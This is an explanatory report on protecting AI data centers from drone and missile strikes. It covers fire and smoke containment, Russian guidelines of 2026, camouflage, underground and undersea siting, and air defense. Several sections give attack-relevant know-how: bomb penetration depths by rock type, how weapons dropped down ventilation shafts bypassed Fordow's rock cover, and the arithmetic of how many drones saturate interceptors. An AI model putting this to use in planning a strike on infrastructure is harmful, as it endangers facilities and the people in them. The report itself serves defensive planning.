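Fire compartments inside the building limit the damage. Each data hall has walls, floors and doors that resist fire for a set time, and builders seal the holes where cables and pipes pass through. On the hypothetical 500 MW campus, keeping a fire in one hall limits the loss of computing equipment to $260 million. The loss could reach $1.3 billion if the fire spread through all five halls of a building.

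An explosion can crack the walls meant to contain fire, so the partitions nearest the outside need blast resistance as well as a fire rating. Designers of explosives plants have long worked on the same problem, and their American manual, *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions*, explains how to keep an explosion in one part of a building from spreading to another and how to protect valuable equipment.

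Suppression systems work differently in a damaged hall. Gas that smothers a fire needs a sealed room and escapes through a hole in the wall. Water still works, but it ruined equipment at Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Operators can limit that damage in several ways:

- Sprinkler pipes that stay dry until detectors confirm a fire won't flood the hall when a fragment breaks one.
- Separate valves for each hall let crews stop the water where nothing is burning.
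- Drains and raised thresholds keep the water from running next door.
- Separate power switches for each hall, which the fire service knows about in advance, may spare the whole building from a shutdown like the one in the UAE.

Smoke is the greatest danger to a data center that cools its servers with outside air. A hall with 10 MW of servers needs about 690 cubic meters of outside air every second if the air warms by 12 °C on its way through. If something nearby is burning, the fans also pull in smoke, as in T-invariant's disputed account of the Yandex fires.

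Filters help, but ordinary dust filters let much of the fine soot through, and finer ones restrict airflow and clog quickly in heavy smoke. The operator can instead close shutters in the air intakes when detectors sense smoke, but this stops the cooling, so the servers have to be shut down within minutes. Service is interrupted for a time but the machines stay clean, which is worthwhile if replacing them would take years.

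Liquid cooling in a closed loop largely avoids the choice. Indoor fans recirculate the hall's air through cooling coils to remove the remaining heat, so the hall needs only a little fresh air for its staff. The operator can finely filter this fresh air and keep the indoor pressure slightly higher than outside so that smoke doesn't leak in. A fragment can still pierce a coil in the chillers outside. Isolation valves between sections keep one leak from draining the whole system, but they can't replace the lost cooling capacity.

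### What owners can add to a working site

Without shutting down the servers, owners can put nets over outdoor equipment, build free-standing concrete walls around generators and pumps, seal cable openings, and fit air intakes with smoke detectors and shutters. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, told Stokel-Walker that he recommended screens around generators and ventilation units. Russian operators began putting up anti-drone nets after the October strikes, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. CNews reports that experts expect protective work at Russian sites to take six months to a year.

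A screen too close to a chiller traps warm air and reduces the chiller's capacity, and snow or ice on a net can bring down its frame. A specialist at the Russian technology company Softline told CNews that most of the cost is in supports, fastenings and installation rather than the mesh.

Adding a heavier roof to an existing building is seldom practical. Thirty centimeters of concrete weighs about 720 kg per square meter, or roughly 1,400 tonnes over a 2,000-square-meter hall, and the columns and foundations of a commercial data center cannot carry that much extra weight. The owner can build a second roof above the first, supported by separate columns, if the site has room for them. The owner cannot increase the spacing between buildings without moving them, and converting a hall from outside-air to liquid cooling usually requires new pipes and new servers.

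Insurance may give owners another reason to install screens, nets and jamming equipment. An underwriter said in Kommersant's *ЦОД под щитом* (2026) that an insurer can take these measures into account when pricing a policy.

### The Russian guidelines of October 2026

Russia's digital ministry responded to the strikes with guidelines for all planned, unfinished and operating data centers, regardless of owner. Their content is publicly known only from the newspaper Kommersant's summary of 25 October, *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА для участников рынка ЦОДов* (2026). Other outlets repeat that account and do not independently confirm the details. According to TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar*, the ministry confirmed to Kommersant that it had finished the document and sent it to the organizations concerned.

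The ministry classifies critical data centers by the consequences of losing them. The siting advice in the table comes from Klerk's *Для российских ЦОДов определили правила защиты от беспилотников*, which also draws on Kommersant.

| Category | Consequence of loss | Recommended siting |
|---|---|---|
| K1, strategic | May disrupt key state functions for an hour or more | Underground, in rock or in a bunker |
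| K2, regional or sectoral | May disrupt economically or socially important systems for four hours or more | Permanent above-ground building |
| K3, corporate | Serious losses for particular organizations, without wide consequences for the state | Ordinary above-ground building |

Planners also have to consider how close a site is to the national border, airfields, fuel and energy facilities and major transport hubs, according to iXBT's *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). These facilities attract attacks, and a drone that misses one may hit a nearby building. Distance from the border gives more warning time, but a distant site may still be within range, since Ukrainian drones have already reached the Volga.

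In every category, the structure should protect the data halls, cooling and power supply from blast and fragments. The ministry also recommends jamming and other counter-drone systems, along with reserves for critical services. It plans a single situation center through which operators would work with the military and emergency services. Industry representatives say in iXBT's *Российские ЦОДы защитят от атак дронов* that a site's needs depend on its circumstances, and that some may need barriers and nets while others may need local jamming and reserves in distant places.

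The published accounts give no warhead size, wall thickness or permitted damage. An engineer would need these numbers because they help determine what protection costs and whether it works. VSK's specification is more useful to a builder in this respect, although it comes from a single customer. Reports also differ on the burial advice, which The Insider applies to strategic sites still under construction, while Klerk makes no such distinction. The difference matters a lot to the owner of an existing K1 site, which can hardly be moved underground.

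The definitions sort sites by harm to the state, so a literal reading would put a company's AI training cluster in K3 and allow it an ordinary building, even though it may hold the most expensive chips in the country. The cluster could stop for a month without any state function failing. A state that regards AI development as a strategic asset would also need to consider the time and cost of replacing the chips when it classifies sites.

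The ministry went further in November, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* (2026). It would rather see data centers go underground than abroad, and by the end of the year it plans to prepare support, including subsidized loans, for construction in the regions.

### Camouflage

The ministry advises making existing data centers less visible from the air. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* describes this as camouflage, but the reports don't explain how to do it. JIATF 401 suggests screens that block the view, clutter that breaks up the outline from above, decoys, and tents over equipment. One of its photographs shows a tent hiding a data center's backup generators.

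None of these can hide a large campus from satellites. Construction takes years, and archived images show the foundations, power lines and cooling yards as they are built. A net put up afterwards cannot conceal a location that an attacker has already recorded. Data centers are hard to conceal, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and their owners usually have to announce them to investors, customers and planning authorities.

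Heat is even harder to hide. The hypothetical campus gives off about 650 MW of it day and night, as much as strong midday sunshine (about one kilowatt per square meter) delivers to 0.65 square kilometers of ground. Most of this heat leaves through a much smaller area of coils and fans, and an infrared sensor can detect their warm surfaces against cool ground. Camouflage over them has to let air through, or the cooling fails. Evaporative towers have cooler surfaces but produce visible plumes of mist in cold weather.

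Camouflage is more useful for hiding details of a campus than for hiding its location. An attacker who knows where the campus is may not know which of forty identical enclosures hold working generators, or whether last week's strike destroyed the pumps. Covers and decoys can preserve that uncertainty, provided the owner puts them up before the equipment arrives. They may also confuse drones that steer by machine vision in the last part of the flight. Jamming does not stop these drones because they need no radio link. Covers and decoys add little protection against a drone that flies to fixed coordinates and hits the data hall, which is too large to disguise as anything else.

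## Putting data centers underground

A thick layer of soil or rock can stop weapons that would break through any practical concrete roof. It protects the servers, but much of the equipment that powers and cools them has to stay outside. How much burial helps therefore depends on what lies above the data halls, how the heat gets out and how large the computer is.

### Three kinds of underground site

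For shallow burial, builders dig a pit, put up a strong concrete structure and cover it with a few meters of soil. The soil stops fragments and spreads the force of an explosion over a wider area of roof. But three meters of soil weighs about 5.4 tonnes per square meter, more than seven times as much as a 30 cm concrete slab, so the structure needs arches or closely spaced columns. Builders can lay a second slab, called a burster slab, near the top of the soil to make a weapon explode there instead of against the roof.

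Most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters (Miller, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, 2026). Converting one saves much of the digging, but the owner has to accept its depth, ceiling height and tunnel width. Protection varies so much among these sites that a customer can learn very little about it from the word "bunker".

Survival Condo, a Kansas company, offers bunkers 60 meters down with concrete walls 2.7 meters thick, modeled on American Cold War missile silos. A physicist told Semafor that a missile that hit such a structure directly, or landed within about 300 meters, would still damage it. None of the bunker builders in the article could point to a completed data center.

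Deep rock caverns are purpose-built chambers under tens or hundreds of meters of rock. The best-known example is the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, which the United States built inside a granite mountain to keep its military command working after a nuclear strike. It has operated since 1967.

The table covers the data halls only.

| Type | Usual cover | What it can withstand if well built | What may defeat it |
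|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow burial | A few meters of soil and concrete | One-way attack drones, near misses by missiles, some direct hits | Penetrating bombs, including those of about 900 kg |
| Converted mine or bunker | From a few meters to more than 100 | Drones and most ordinary missiles | Penetrating weapons where the cover is thin or cracked |
| Deep rock cavern | Tens to hundreds of meters of rock | Nearly all conventional weapons that hit the rock above the halls | Heavy bombs that enter through shafts, or repeated hits in one place |

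### How far a bomb goes into the ground

A penetrating weapon has a narrow body and a thick steel case that stays intact as it drives into the ground. It goes deeper if it is faster or has more weight per square centimeter of cross-section, but the type of ground affects depth even more.

The American GBU-57, the heaviest bunker-busting bomb, would reach about 80 meters in silty clay but only 7.9 meters in medium-strength rock, according to a reporter's calculation in an article on Michigan Public (2025). The reporter used an equation from a 2005 study by the US National Academies to check the 60-meter depth that news graphics often give. Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the study, told the reporter that the result depends enormously on the kind of rock.

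By that estimate, eight meters of sound rock gives the same protection against the bomb as eighty meters of clay. An owner should therefore have the ground surveyed before paying to dig deeper. A bomb penetrates farther into cracked or weathered rock, so the survey has to cover the whole area above the halls.

A bomb can damage an underground hall without reaching it. The explosion crushes the nearby rock, cracks the rock farther out and sends out a shock wave that can throw slabs off the hall's ceiling. Engineers leave extra rock below the deepest point a bomb is expected to reach, bolt steel mesh to the ceiling and mount the racks on springs. A second bomb may also follow the first one's hole, so a roof thick enough for one hit may fail after several.

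### Fordow after June 2025

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the best public test of deep burial against penetrating weapons. Public estimates usually place its halls 80 to 90 meters below the surface of a mountain. On 21 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s in a raid on Iranian nuclear sites (European Security & Defence, 2025). Analysts had been unsure whether the bomb could penetrate deep enough to destroy Fordow, according to the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests*. A single bomb is calculated to penetrate 7.9 meters of medium-strength rock, so it would stop more than 70 meters above the halls.

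General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the bombers dropped their weapons down the plant's ventilation shafts, where they exploded in a planned sequence meant to break into the facility. Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025) reports that American planners had prepared for more than ten years. Shafts can let weapons bypass the rock that protects a cavern. Designers can place them well to the side of the server halls and connect them through bent tunnels, so that a weapon falling down a shaft doesn't end up above the servers.

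Officials disagreed about the damage from the first day:

- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 22 June that the raid had destroyed Fordow's capabilities. At the same briefing, Caine said the damage assessment was still pending.
- A leaked preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at less than six months. It found some centrifuges intact and the lower structures at Fordow and Isfahan still operational, although their entrances had caved in, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.
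- The White House spoke of "total obliteration", in a statement that Fortune (2025) quotes.
- Israeli officials believed that Iran's enriched uranium lay buried under Fordow and Isfahan. The country's atomic energy agency said the damage could last if Iran did not regain access to its nuclear material.
- The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, also suggested a setback of months, as Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, noted.

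Some of these statements are about different things. The White House was describing physical destruction, the DIA estimated how long recovery would take, and the Israeli agency was concerned with access. An intact hall is useless if nobody can reach it. Such disputes are common after air strikes. A scholar of intelligence writing for American University (2025) recalls that military leaders and the CIA argued over damage to Iraqi armored forces in the first Gulf War, even though those targets stood in the open. Damage to a cavern is harder to judge because satellite photographs don't show the inside.

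Evidence from 2026 suggests that the loss of use lasted much longer than six months, but it doesn't settle whether the halls survived. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* describes satellite images that showed no repairs at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, but some at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain. In late October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. His statement conflicts with the images of Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, unless his agency counts a different set of sites.

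Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reported that by November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran may have left Fordow closed because repairs would invite another attack. An estimate of repair time is of little use if the owner decides not to repair. The uranium may have survived the damage to the plants. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

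Fordow is only a partial guide to how an underground data center would fare. Centrifuges spin so fast that a shock or a sudden power cut can wreck them, and servers mounted on springs should tolerate more. But a large data center gives off far more heat than an enrichment plant and needs larger connections to the surface.

### Carrying the heat out

Engineers can calculate how much water or air a data center needs from one formula:

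heat = flow × density × heat capacity × temperature rise

Heat is in watts, flow in cubic meters per second and density in kilograms per cubic meter. Heat capacity is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4,186 joules for water and 1,005 for air. For 1 GW of heat and water that warms by 10 °C:

flow = 1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) ≈ 24 cubic meters per second

Air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter, warmed by 15 °C, gives:

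flow = 1,000,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 55,000 cubic meters per second

A 10 MW site produces one-hundredth of the heat and needs one-hundredth of the flow. The table also gives the size of the openings, assuming water moves at 3 meters per second and air at 10.

| Heat | Water flow | Diameter of one water pipe | Air flow | Area of one air duct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.24 m³/s | 0.32 m | 550 m³/s | 55 m² |
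| 1 GW | 24 m³/s | 3.2 m | 55,000 m³/s | 5,500 m² |

Each cooling system needs one opening for flow in and another for flow out. A 10 MW site could use air cooling, but it would need two openings the size of small road tunnels. At 1 GW, each air duct would need a cross-section three-quarters the area of a soccer field, which would defeat the purpose of burying the site. Large underground sites therefore have to use water to carry their heat out.

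In cooling pipes that run 300 meters down from the surface, the weight of the water raises the pressure at the bottom to about 30 times normal air pressure, which is too much for the equipment next to the servers. Engineers therefore put heat exchangers underground, where a high-pressure loop from the surface takes heat from a separate low-pressure loop in the data halls. The pumps only have to overcome friction, because in a closed loop the weight of the water going down balances the weight of the water coming up.

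The natural coolness of rock helps much less than it seems to. Iron Mountain's underground site in Pennsylvania stays at 12 to 13 °C, which Miller describes as ideal for storing sensitive materials, and Semafor reports that lower temperatures underground reduce the need for cooling equipment. This is true for a room full of paper or a few servers. Rock conducts heat slowly, and the rock nearest the wall soon warms up. The heat that each square meter of wall can absorb is roughly

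q = kΔT / √(παt)

where k is the rock's conductivity, ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than the deep rock, α measures how fast heat spreads through the rock, and t is time in seconds. For typical granite and a wall 20 °C warmer than the rock, q is only about 18 watts after a month. A hall 100 meters long, 20 wide and 10 high has 6,400 square meters of walls, floor and ceiling, which would absorb about 114 kilowatts. That is roughly the heat of one AI rack.

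An underground reservoir can absorb a small site's heat when outside cooling is interrupted. Absorbing 10 MW for a day takes about 21,000 cubic meters of water, or eight Olympic swimming pools, if the water warms by 10 °C. An old mine may have room for that. A 1 GW site would need 2.1 million cubic meters, enough to fill more than 10 km of tunnel 20 meters wide and 10 meters high.

### The parts that stay exposed

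Water from the data halls has to pass its heat to the air, a river or the sea. Cooling towers need at least 36,000 cubic meters of water a day to remove 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporation. A site on a river or coast can do without towers, but it needs an intake, debris screens and an outlet for the warm water. Engineers can bury the pumps and pipes, but not the intake opening.

An underground data center draws electricity from a grid that runs mostly overhead. Owners can put transformers in dedicated caverns, with fire walls between the transformers, and run the last few kilometers of cable through a tunnel, but the cable still meets the grid on the surface. Underground diesel generators need additional openings to bring in air for combustion and expel hot exhaust.

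People, spare parts and new racks enter an underground data center through tunnels. An explosion at a tunnel mouth can block the entrance and send a blast wave down the tunnel, where it weakens much more slowly than in the open because it has no room to spread. Builders use bends, side chambers and heavy doors to weaken the blast before it reaches the data halls. Ventilation shafts need blast valves, which the pressure wave pushes shut. A second entrance far from the first lets crews get in if the first collapses.

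Suppose the hypothetical 500 MW campus is underground and a drone attack disables all its cooling towers. If the pipes hold 5,000 cubic meters of water, that water can absorb the servers' heat for about seven minutes while it warms by another 10 °C. The operator has to shut the servers down within that time. All $13 billion of computing equipment survives but stands idle until crews restore the cooling.

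Saving the chips is still a large gain for the owner, especially if export controls would prevent it from buying replacements. Fans, pumps and cooling tower parts are ordinary industrial goods, and repairs can begin as soon as workers can safely reach the surface. But an owner who mainly wants uninterrupted service also needs several cooling yards, far enough apart that one attack doesn't disable them all, and connected by buried pipes with valves between sections. If five yards can carry the full load, an owner with seven can lose two without reducing computing.

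### Existing sites and a modern AI campus

The underground data centers in use today are mostly small. Pionen, about 30 meters below Stockholm, was built in 1943 as a civil defense shelter. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs it with backup power from diesel engines built for German submarines. Such engines typically deliver one to a few megawatts each, which suggests the site uses well below 1 percent of the power of a 1 GW campus. Bahnhof is converting a second wartime bunker, under Gothenburg.

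Iron Mountain's site in Pennsylvania, a limestone mine until the early 1950s, has much more room, with 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square meters) of data center space according to Semafor. At five square meters per rack, including aisles, it would hold about 6,000 racks. These would give off 60 MW of heat if they were ordinary 10-kilowatt racks and 600 MW if they were 100-kilowatt AI racks. The site has the floor space for a large AI campus, but a cooling system sized for ordinary racks would remove only a tenth of the AI racks' heat.

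Most underground data centers are small. The main exception is Lefdal, a former olivine mine beside a Norwegian fjord. Its operator has marketed a potential capacity of around 200 MW and cools it with cold water from the fjord. Reusing the mine avoids excavation, and the fjord water avoids the need for cooling towers, but few places have a large dry mine next to deep, cold water. Operators in Switzerland and Britain have converted military bunkers, mainly for secure storage and hosting. These businesses need relatively little power because their customers pay to protect data, and even valuable data may fit in a few racks.

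None of these sites is a precedent for a gigawatt of AI chips underground.

### Whether the largest computers can go underground

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that burial cannot reliably protect a state's bid for AI dominance from sabotage by rivals. It says that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be far more complex than cooling a smaller site, and that adapting an underground facility for ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. According to the paper, burial would also take years longer and cost far more, and it would not stop insiders, hackers or sabotage during construction.

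No heat calculation accompanies the cooling claim, and the formula supports it only in part. Two pipes a little over three meters across could carry the heat of a 1 GW computer. Underground hydropower stations already pass much larger flows through rock tunnels, so engineers know how to build such tunnels. Removing the heat at the surface takes about the same equipment as at an ordinary campus. The project is large, but its main weakness is that part of the cooling system remains exposed to attack.

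The growing power of AI racks also makes burial easier, because a data center of a given power needs less floor area. A 1 GW computer needs 10,000 racks of 100 kW, which take up about 50,000 square meters at five square meters each. They would fill 2.5 km of caverns 20 meters wide, or perhaps 5 km with electrical and pump rooms. With 10 kW racks, the caverns would have to be ten times as long. Semafor notes that some data centers cover millions of square feet and would be difficult to bury, but much of that area belongs to older, less dense designs. The Yandex campus at Kaluga has 1.4 million square feet for 63 MW, according to Tom's Hardware. The data halls of a 1 GW AI computer could fit in less than half that area.

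Hendrycks and his colleagues make a stronger case that underground data centers are hard to expand. A 1 GW cavern site expanded to 10 GW would need 240 cubic meters of cooling water a second and at least 25 km of caverns. Crews would have to blast rock near running servers, causing dust and vibration. The original tunnels, pipes and cable routes would be too small. On the surface, an owner can add another building while the old ones keep running.

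An owner can prepare for growth by digging spare caverns and making the first tunnels and pipes larger than they initially need to be. Denser racks may also fit more computing into the same hall, if the pipes can carry away the extra heat. But the owner has to pay for spare space years in advance, and it may turn out to be the wrong shape. New generations of AI processors appear every 12 to 18 months, so a cavern that takes several years to build will open with hardware that did not exist when engineers drew the plans.

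Cooling and expansion therefore don't rule out a 1 GW underground data center of fixed size, although nobody has shown that one works. They are much more serious obstacles for a state that wants to multiply its computing tenfold within a few years, the case that matters most to Hendrycks and his colleagues. Burying a data center of a few tens of megawatts is more realistic today, and a country with suitable mines and cold water might manage a few hundred.

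### Plans in Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Rostelecom, Russia's largest telecommunications company, is developing underground data centers and discussing one with the mining company Nornickel, according to CNews, which cites the newspaper Vedomosti. A Rostelecom manager described three levels of protection: a reserve site with copies of the data, computing spread over distant sites, and, for the most serious threats, an underground data center. The company adapts each design to the customer's needs and budget. In October another Rostelecom executive had called for "doomsday" data centers from which operators could restore services after losing their main sites.

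Experts cited by Inc. Russia (2026) think the likely reasons for the partnership are Nornickel's power plants, gas fields and experience of working underground. They also say an underground data center needs extra work compared with an ordinary one, namely supporting and waterproofing the rock, monitoring for gas, providing escape routes and hoisting equipment in and out. A suitable site has to be geologically stable and have electricity and network connections, which rules out many old mines.

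Artem Semenikhin, an independent expert, expects Russia to have about five to ten underground sites of 5 to 10 MW each by 2031, enough for 1 to 3 percent of the country's demand. Their combined capacity would be 25 to 100 MW, and the high end is only about one and a half times Kaluga's capacity. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* repeats the forecast and includes an estimate that such sites cost 30 to 40 percent more than conventional ones. That premium applies to small sites, so it can't be assumed to hold for a gigawatt site.

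Sites of this size could keep government databases, payment systems and backup copies running. A 10 MW site could also hold about a hundred AI racks, or some 7,000 processors, enough for useful research but a small fraction of a leading AI company's computing. Inc. Russia describes another proposal, by the governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, to put data centers in worked-out open-pit mines. A pit 300 meters deep could hold a building of 10 to 16 stories, and water from the old workings could help cool it. The pit walls would block some low-flying weapons, but the roof would be exposed.

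The United Arab Emirates had planned a single 5 GW AI campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. After the Iranian strikes, officials began to revise the plan, according to six people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers around the country, and that officials were considering putting some underground. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

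The first 1 GW phase is expected to stay largely as designed, with some protection against air attack. The sources also mention interceptors, jamming, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. Most of the country is flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast. An underground site on the plain would need a pit or deep shafts, and soft ground gives less protection per meter than rock. Summer heat also makes it harder to cool water at the surface. The reported idea of putting only the most sensitive data in the mountains is therefore much easier than burying all 5 GW.

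### Data centers under the sea

Sealing servers in steel containers on the seabed also puts them out of a drone's reach. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a large training computer from treaty inspectors this way. The engineering is the same for an owner who fears missiles.

One paper finds both power and cooling feasible for an undersea computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and the surrounding water absorbs the heat. In an early trial of Microsoft's Project Natick, cooling used only 3 percent of the power. A larger second trial put a module with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and the servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The module drew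 240 kW, so a 200 MW computer would need more than 800 like it. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater modules, but its new site near Shanghai was running at only 2.3 MW in May 2026.

An underwater site shares some weaknesses with an underground one. Its cable has to come ashore, and water transmits the shock of an explosion better than air does. Teague and colleagues cite the 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines as evidence that attackers can damage large structures on the seabed and are hard to identify afterward.

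Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the most serious obstacle to underwater data centers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per processor, a computer with 100,000 processors would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land can replace a part or clean a fiber connector within hours, but nobody can open a sealed underwater container until a ship has raised it. A wealthy state could install many spare processors and network links to work around the failures, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

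## Air defense around data centers

Air defense can protect the transformers and cooling equipment that hardening and burial leave exposed, because it stops incoming weapons before they hit. Point defense protects a single site with weapons placed on or near it, and the site's owner may help pay for it. Area defense covers a whole region and belongs to the state. Both depend on how much warning the crews get and how much ammunition they have.

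### From detection to the second shot

An engagement begins when a sensor detects the weapon. A radar on the campus may first detect a low-flying Shahed drone at about 48 km, which leaves 16 minutes before it arrives, about half the warning that detection at 100 km would give. The jet-powered Geran-3 covers 48 km in about five minutes and a cruise missile in a little over three. Earlier warning requires sensors far outside the campus, which usually only a national network has.

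The crew then has to identify the object, since radar also picks up birds, airliners and friendly drones. Defenders can combine radar, cameras and radio sensors, but Stokel-Walker notes that some new drones transmit no radio signal.

Next, someone with the authority to fire has to decide whether to do so. In each minute of delay, a Shahed drone flies 3 km, a cruise missile flies about 15 km, and a ballistic missile diving at 2 km per second would cover 120 km. A crew that has to phone a headquarters for permission may still stop a propeller drone, but probably not a missile.

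The interceptor also needs time to reach its target far enough away, such as 10 km, that the wreckage falls outside the campus. A drone hit directly overhead may drop its warhead and burning fuel onto the cooling yard.

If the first shot misses, the crew can fire again only if it has time to see the miss. If an interceptor misses a ballistic missile 20 km from the campus, the missile can arrive ten seconds later, which is too soon for the crew to check the result, launch again and hit it at a safe distance. The crew therefore has to fire two interceptors at the start. Against slow drones, it can fire one interceptor at each drone, then a second only at those still flying. If each shot works 80 percent of the time, the crew uses an average of 48 interceptors against 40 drones this way, compared with 80 if it fires in pairs.

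The drones' speed also limits how many of them one gun can handle. A gun with a range of 2 km has 40 seconds to hit a Shahed flying straight at it. If aiming and firing take eight seconds per drone, the gun can shoot at five Shaheds that arrive together. Geran-3s are faster, so it has only 13 seconds and can shoot at just one.

A large campus needs several groups of guns. The planned 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi would be about 5 km on each side if it were square, so a gun in the middle could not reach the corners.

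### The layers and their record

Defenders combine several types of weapon so that if one fails to stop a target, another still can. They use the cheap ones against drones and save the expensive missiles for targets that nothing else can stop.

The most expensive layer uses the PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the American Patriot system. Each one costs $3.9 million, according to a May 2026 article in Small Wars Journal. The other costs in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, and none includes radars, launchers or crews.

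| Layer | What it can stop | Main weakness | Rough cost of one shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation | Drones that steer by other means | Almost nothing |
| Guns | Drones, some cruise missiles | Range of a few kilometers | Hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| Interceptor drones | Propeller drones | Most are too slow for jet drones | A few thousand dollars |
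| Lasers | Small, slow drones | Fog, dust and rain | A few dollars of electricity |
| Short-range missiles | Drones, cruise missiles | Most ballistic missiles | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Patriot-class missiles | Cruise missiles, short-range ballistic missiles | Very small stocks | About $4 million |

A manager at Grim Tech, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones, said such drones had stopped around 90 percent of older Shaheds, according to Defense News' *Ukraine is building a patchwork antiballistic defense, one stopgap at a time* (2026). The figure may be generous, since the company sells interceptors. He added that Russia now attacks Kyiv almost entirely with jet-powered Shaheds, which are too fast for most interceptor drones. Ukraine has to use scarce missiles instead.

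On 7 October 2026, Russia fired 70 missiles and waves of drones at Kyiv and 12 other regions. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 39 of 48 cruise missiles, or 81 percent, but only five ballistic missiles. The other 22 missiles were mostly or entirely ballistic, so by these figures about one in four of that group was shot down.

The United Arab Emirates did better with fuller stocks. It has Patriot, the South Korean M-SAM II and THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes (Binnie, *Ballistic missile attacks on UAE remain steady*, 2026). In the first two days of the war, it intercepted 506 of the 541 Iranian drones it detected, or almost 94 percent, and the other 35 fell on its territory (Times of Oman, *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over 500 drones*, 2026). Drones still hit Amazon's data centers. By 10 March the total had reached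 1,385 of 1,475, about the same rate, but that day the defenders stopped only 26 of 35, or 74 percent (Aletihad, *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs*, 2026). An owner who plans for the average rate may therefore underestimate how many drones get through on a bad day.

Israel claims the best air defense result, with its military saying that Israel and its partners stopped 99 percent of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles in April 2024. A single data center campus cannot reproduce that defense, because American, British and Jordanian aircraft took part and many of the weapons never reached Israeli airspace. Israel's defense ministry said in 2025 that laser prototypes had shot down dozens of drones. That makes lasers promising, but it doesn't show how well they work against a large group of drones in bad weather.

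All these figures come from governments at war. They also count only the weapons that the defenders detected.

### How many weapons get through

A leaker is a weapon that gets past the air defense. The expected number of leakers depends on the interception probability, p, the chance that one shot stops one weapon.

A single shot misses with probability 1 − p. If the shots are independent, meaning that one miss makes another no more likely, n shots at the same weapon all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For N weapons, the average number of leakers is

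L = N × (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that none gets through is lower than many people expect, because the defender has to succeed against every weapon:

P(no leakers) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᴺ

The table shows the results for 40 drones and an interception probability of 0.8.

| Shots at each drone | Interceptors fired | Average leakers | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | About 1 in 7,500 |
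| 2 | 80 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.3 | 73% |

With two shots at each of 40 drones, the defense stops 96 percent of them on average, and at least one still reaches the campus four times out of five. At the Emirati interception rate for the first two days, an average of 2.6 of the 40 would get through, with a 7 percent chance that none would. The success rate of a single shot can't be worked out from the Emirati totals, because one shot per drone at 94 percent and two shots at 75 percent each would both give roughly that interception rate.

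If a missile or drone gets past air defenses and hits one data hall, most of the others can keep working, but a hit on shared equipment such as the substation may shut down much of the campus. Walls around this equipment can therefore reduce the damage, and may cost the owner less than a third layer of interceptors.

### Why real defenses do worse

Shots in a real battle are not independent. Two interceptors that follow the same faulty radar track will both miss. Fog blocks every camera and laser on the site at once. Drones that arrive together from one direction overload the same few guns.

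Suppose the interception probability is 0.95 on two nights out of three and 0.5 on the third, perhaps because of the weather. The average is still 0.8. With two shots at each of 40 drones, the defender lets through an average of 0.1 drones on a good night and 10 on a bad one. Over many attacks the average is 3.4, about twice the 1.6 expected if the probability were always 0.8. Most nights would pass without a hit, so the owner might overestimate the defense. Combining different kinds of sensors and weapons reduces this risk, because fog that blocks a laser doesn't stop a radar-guided gun.

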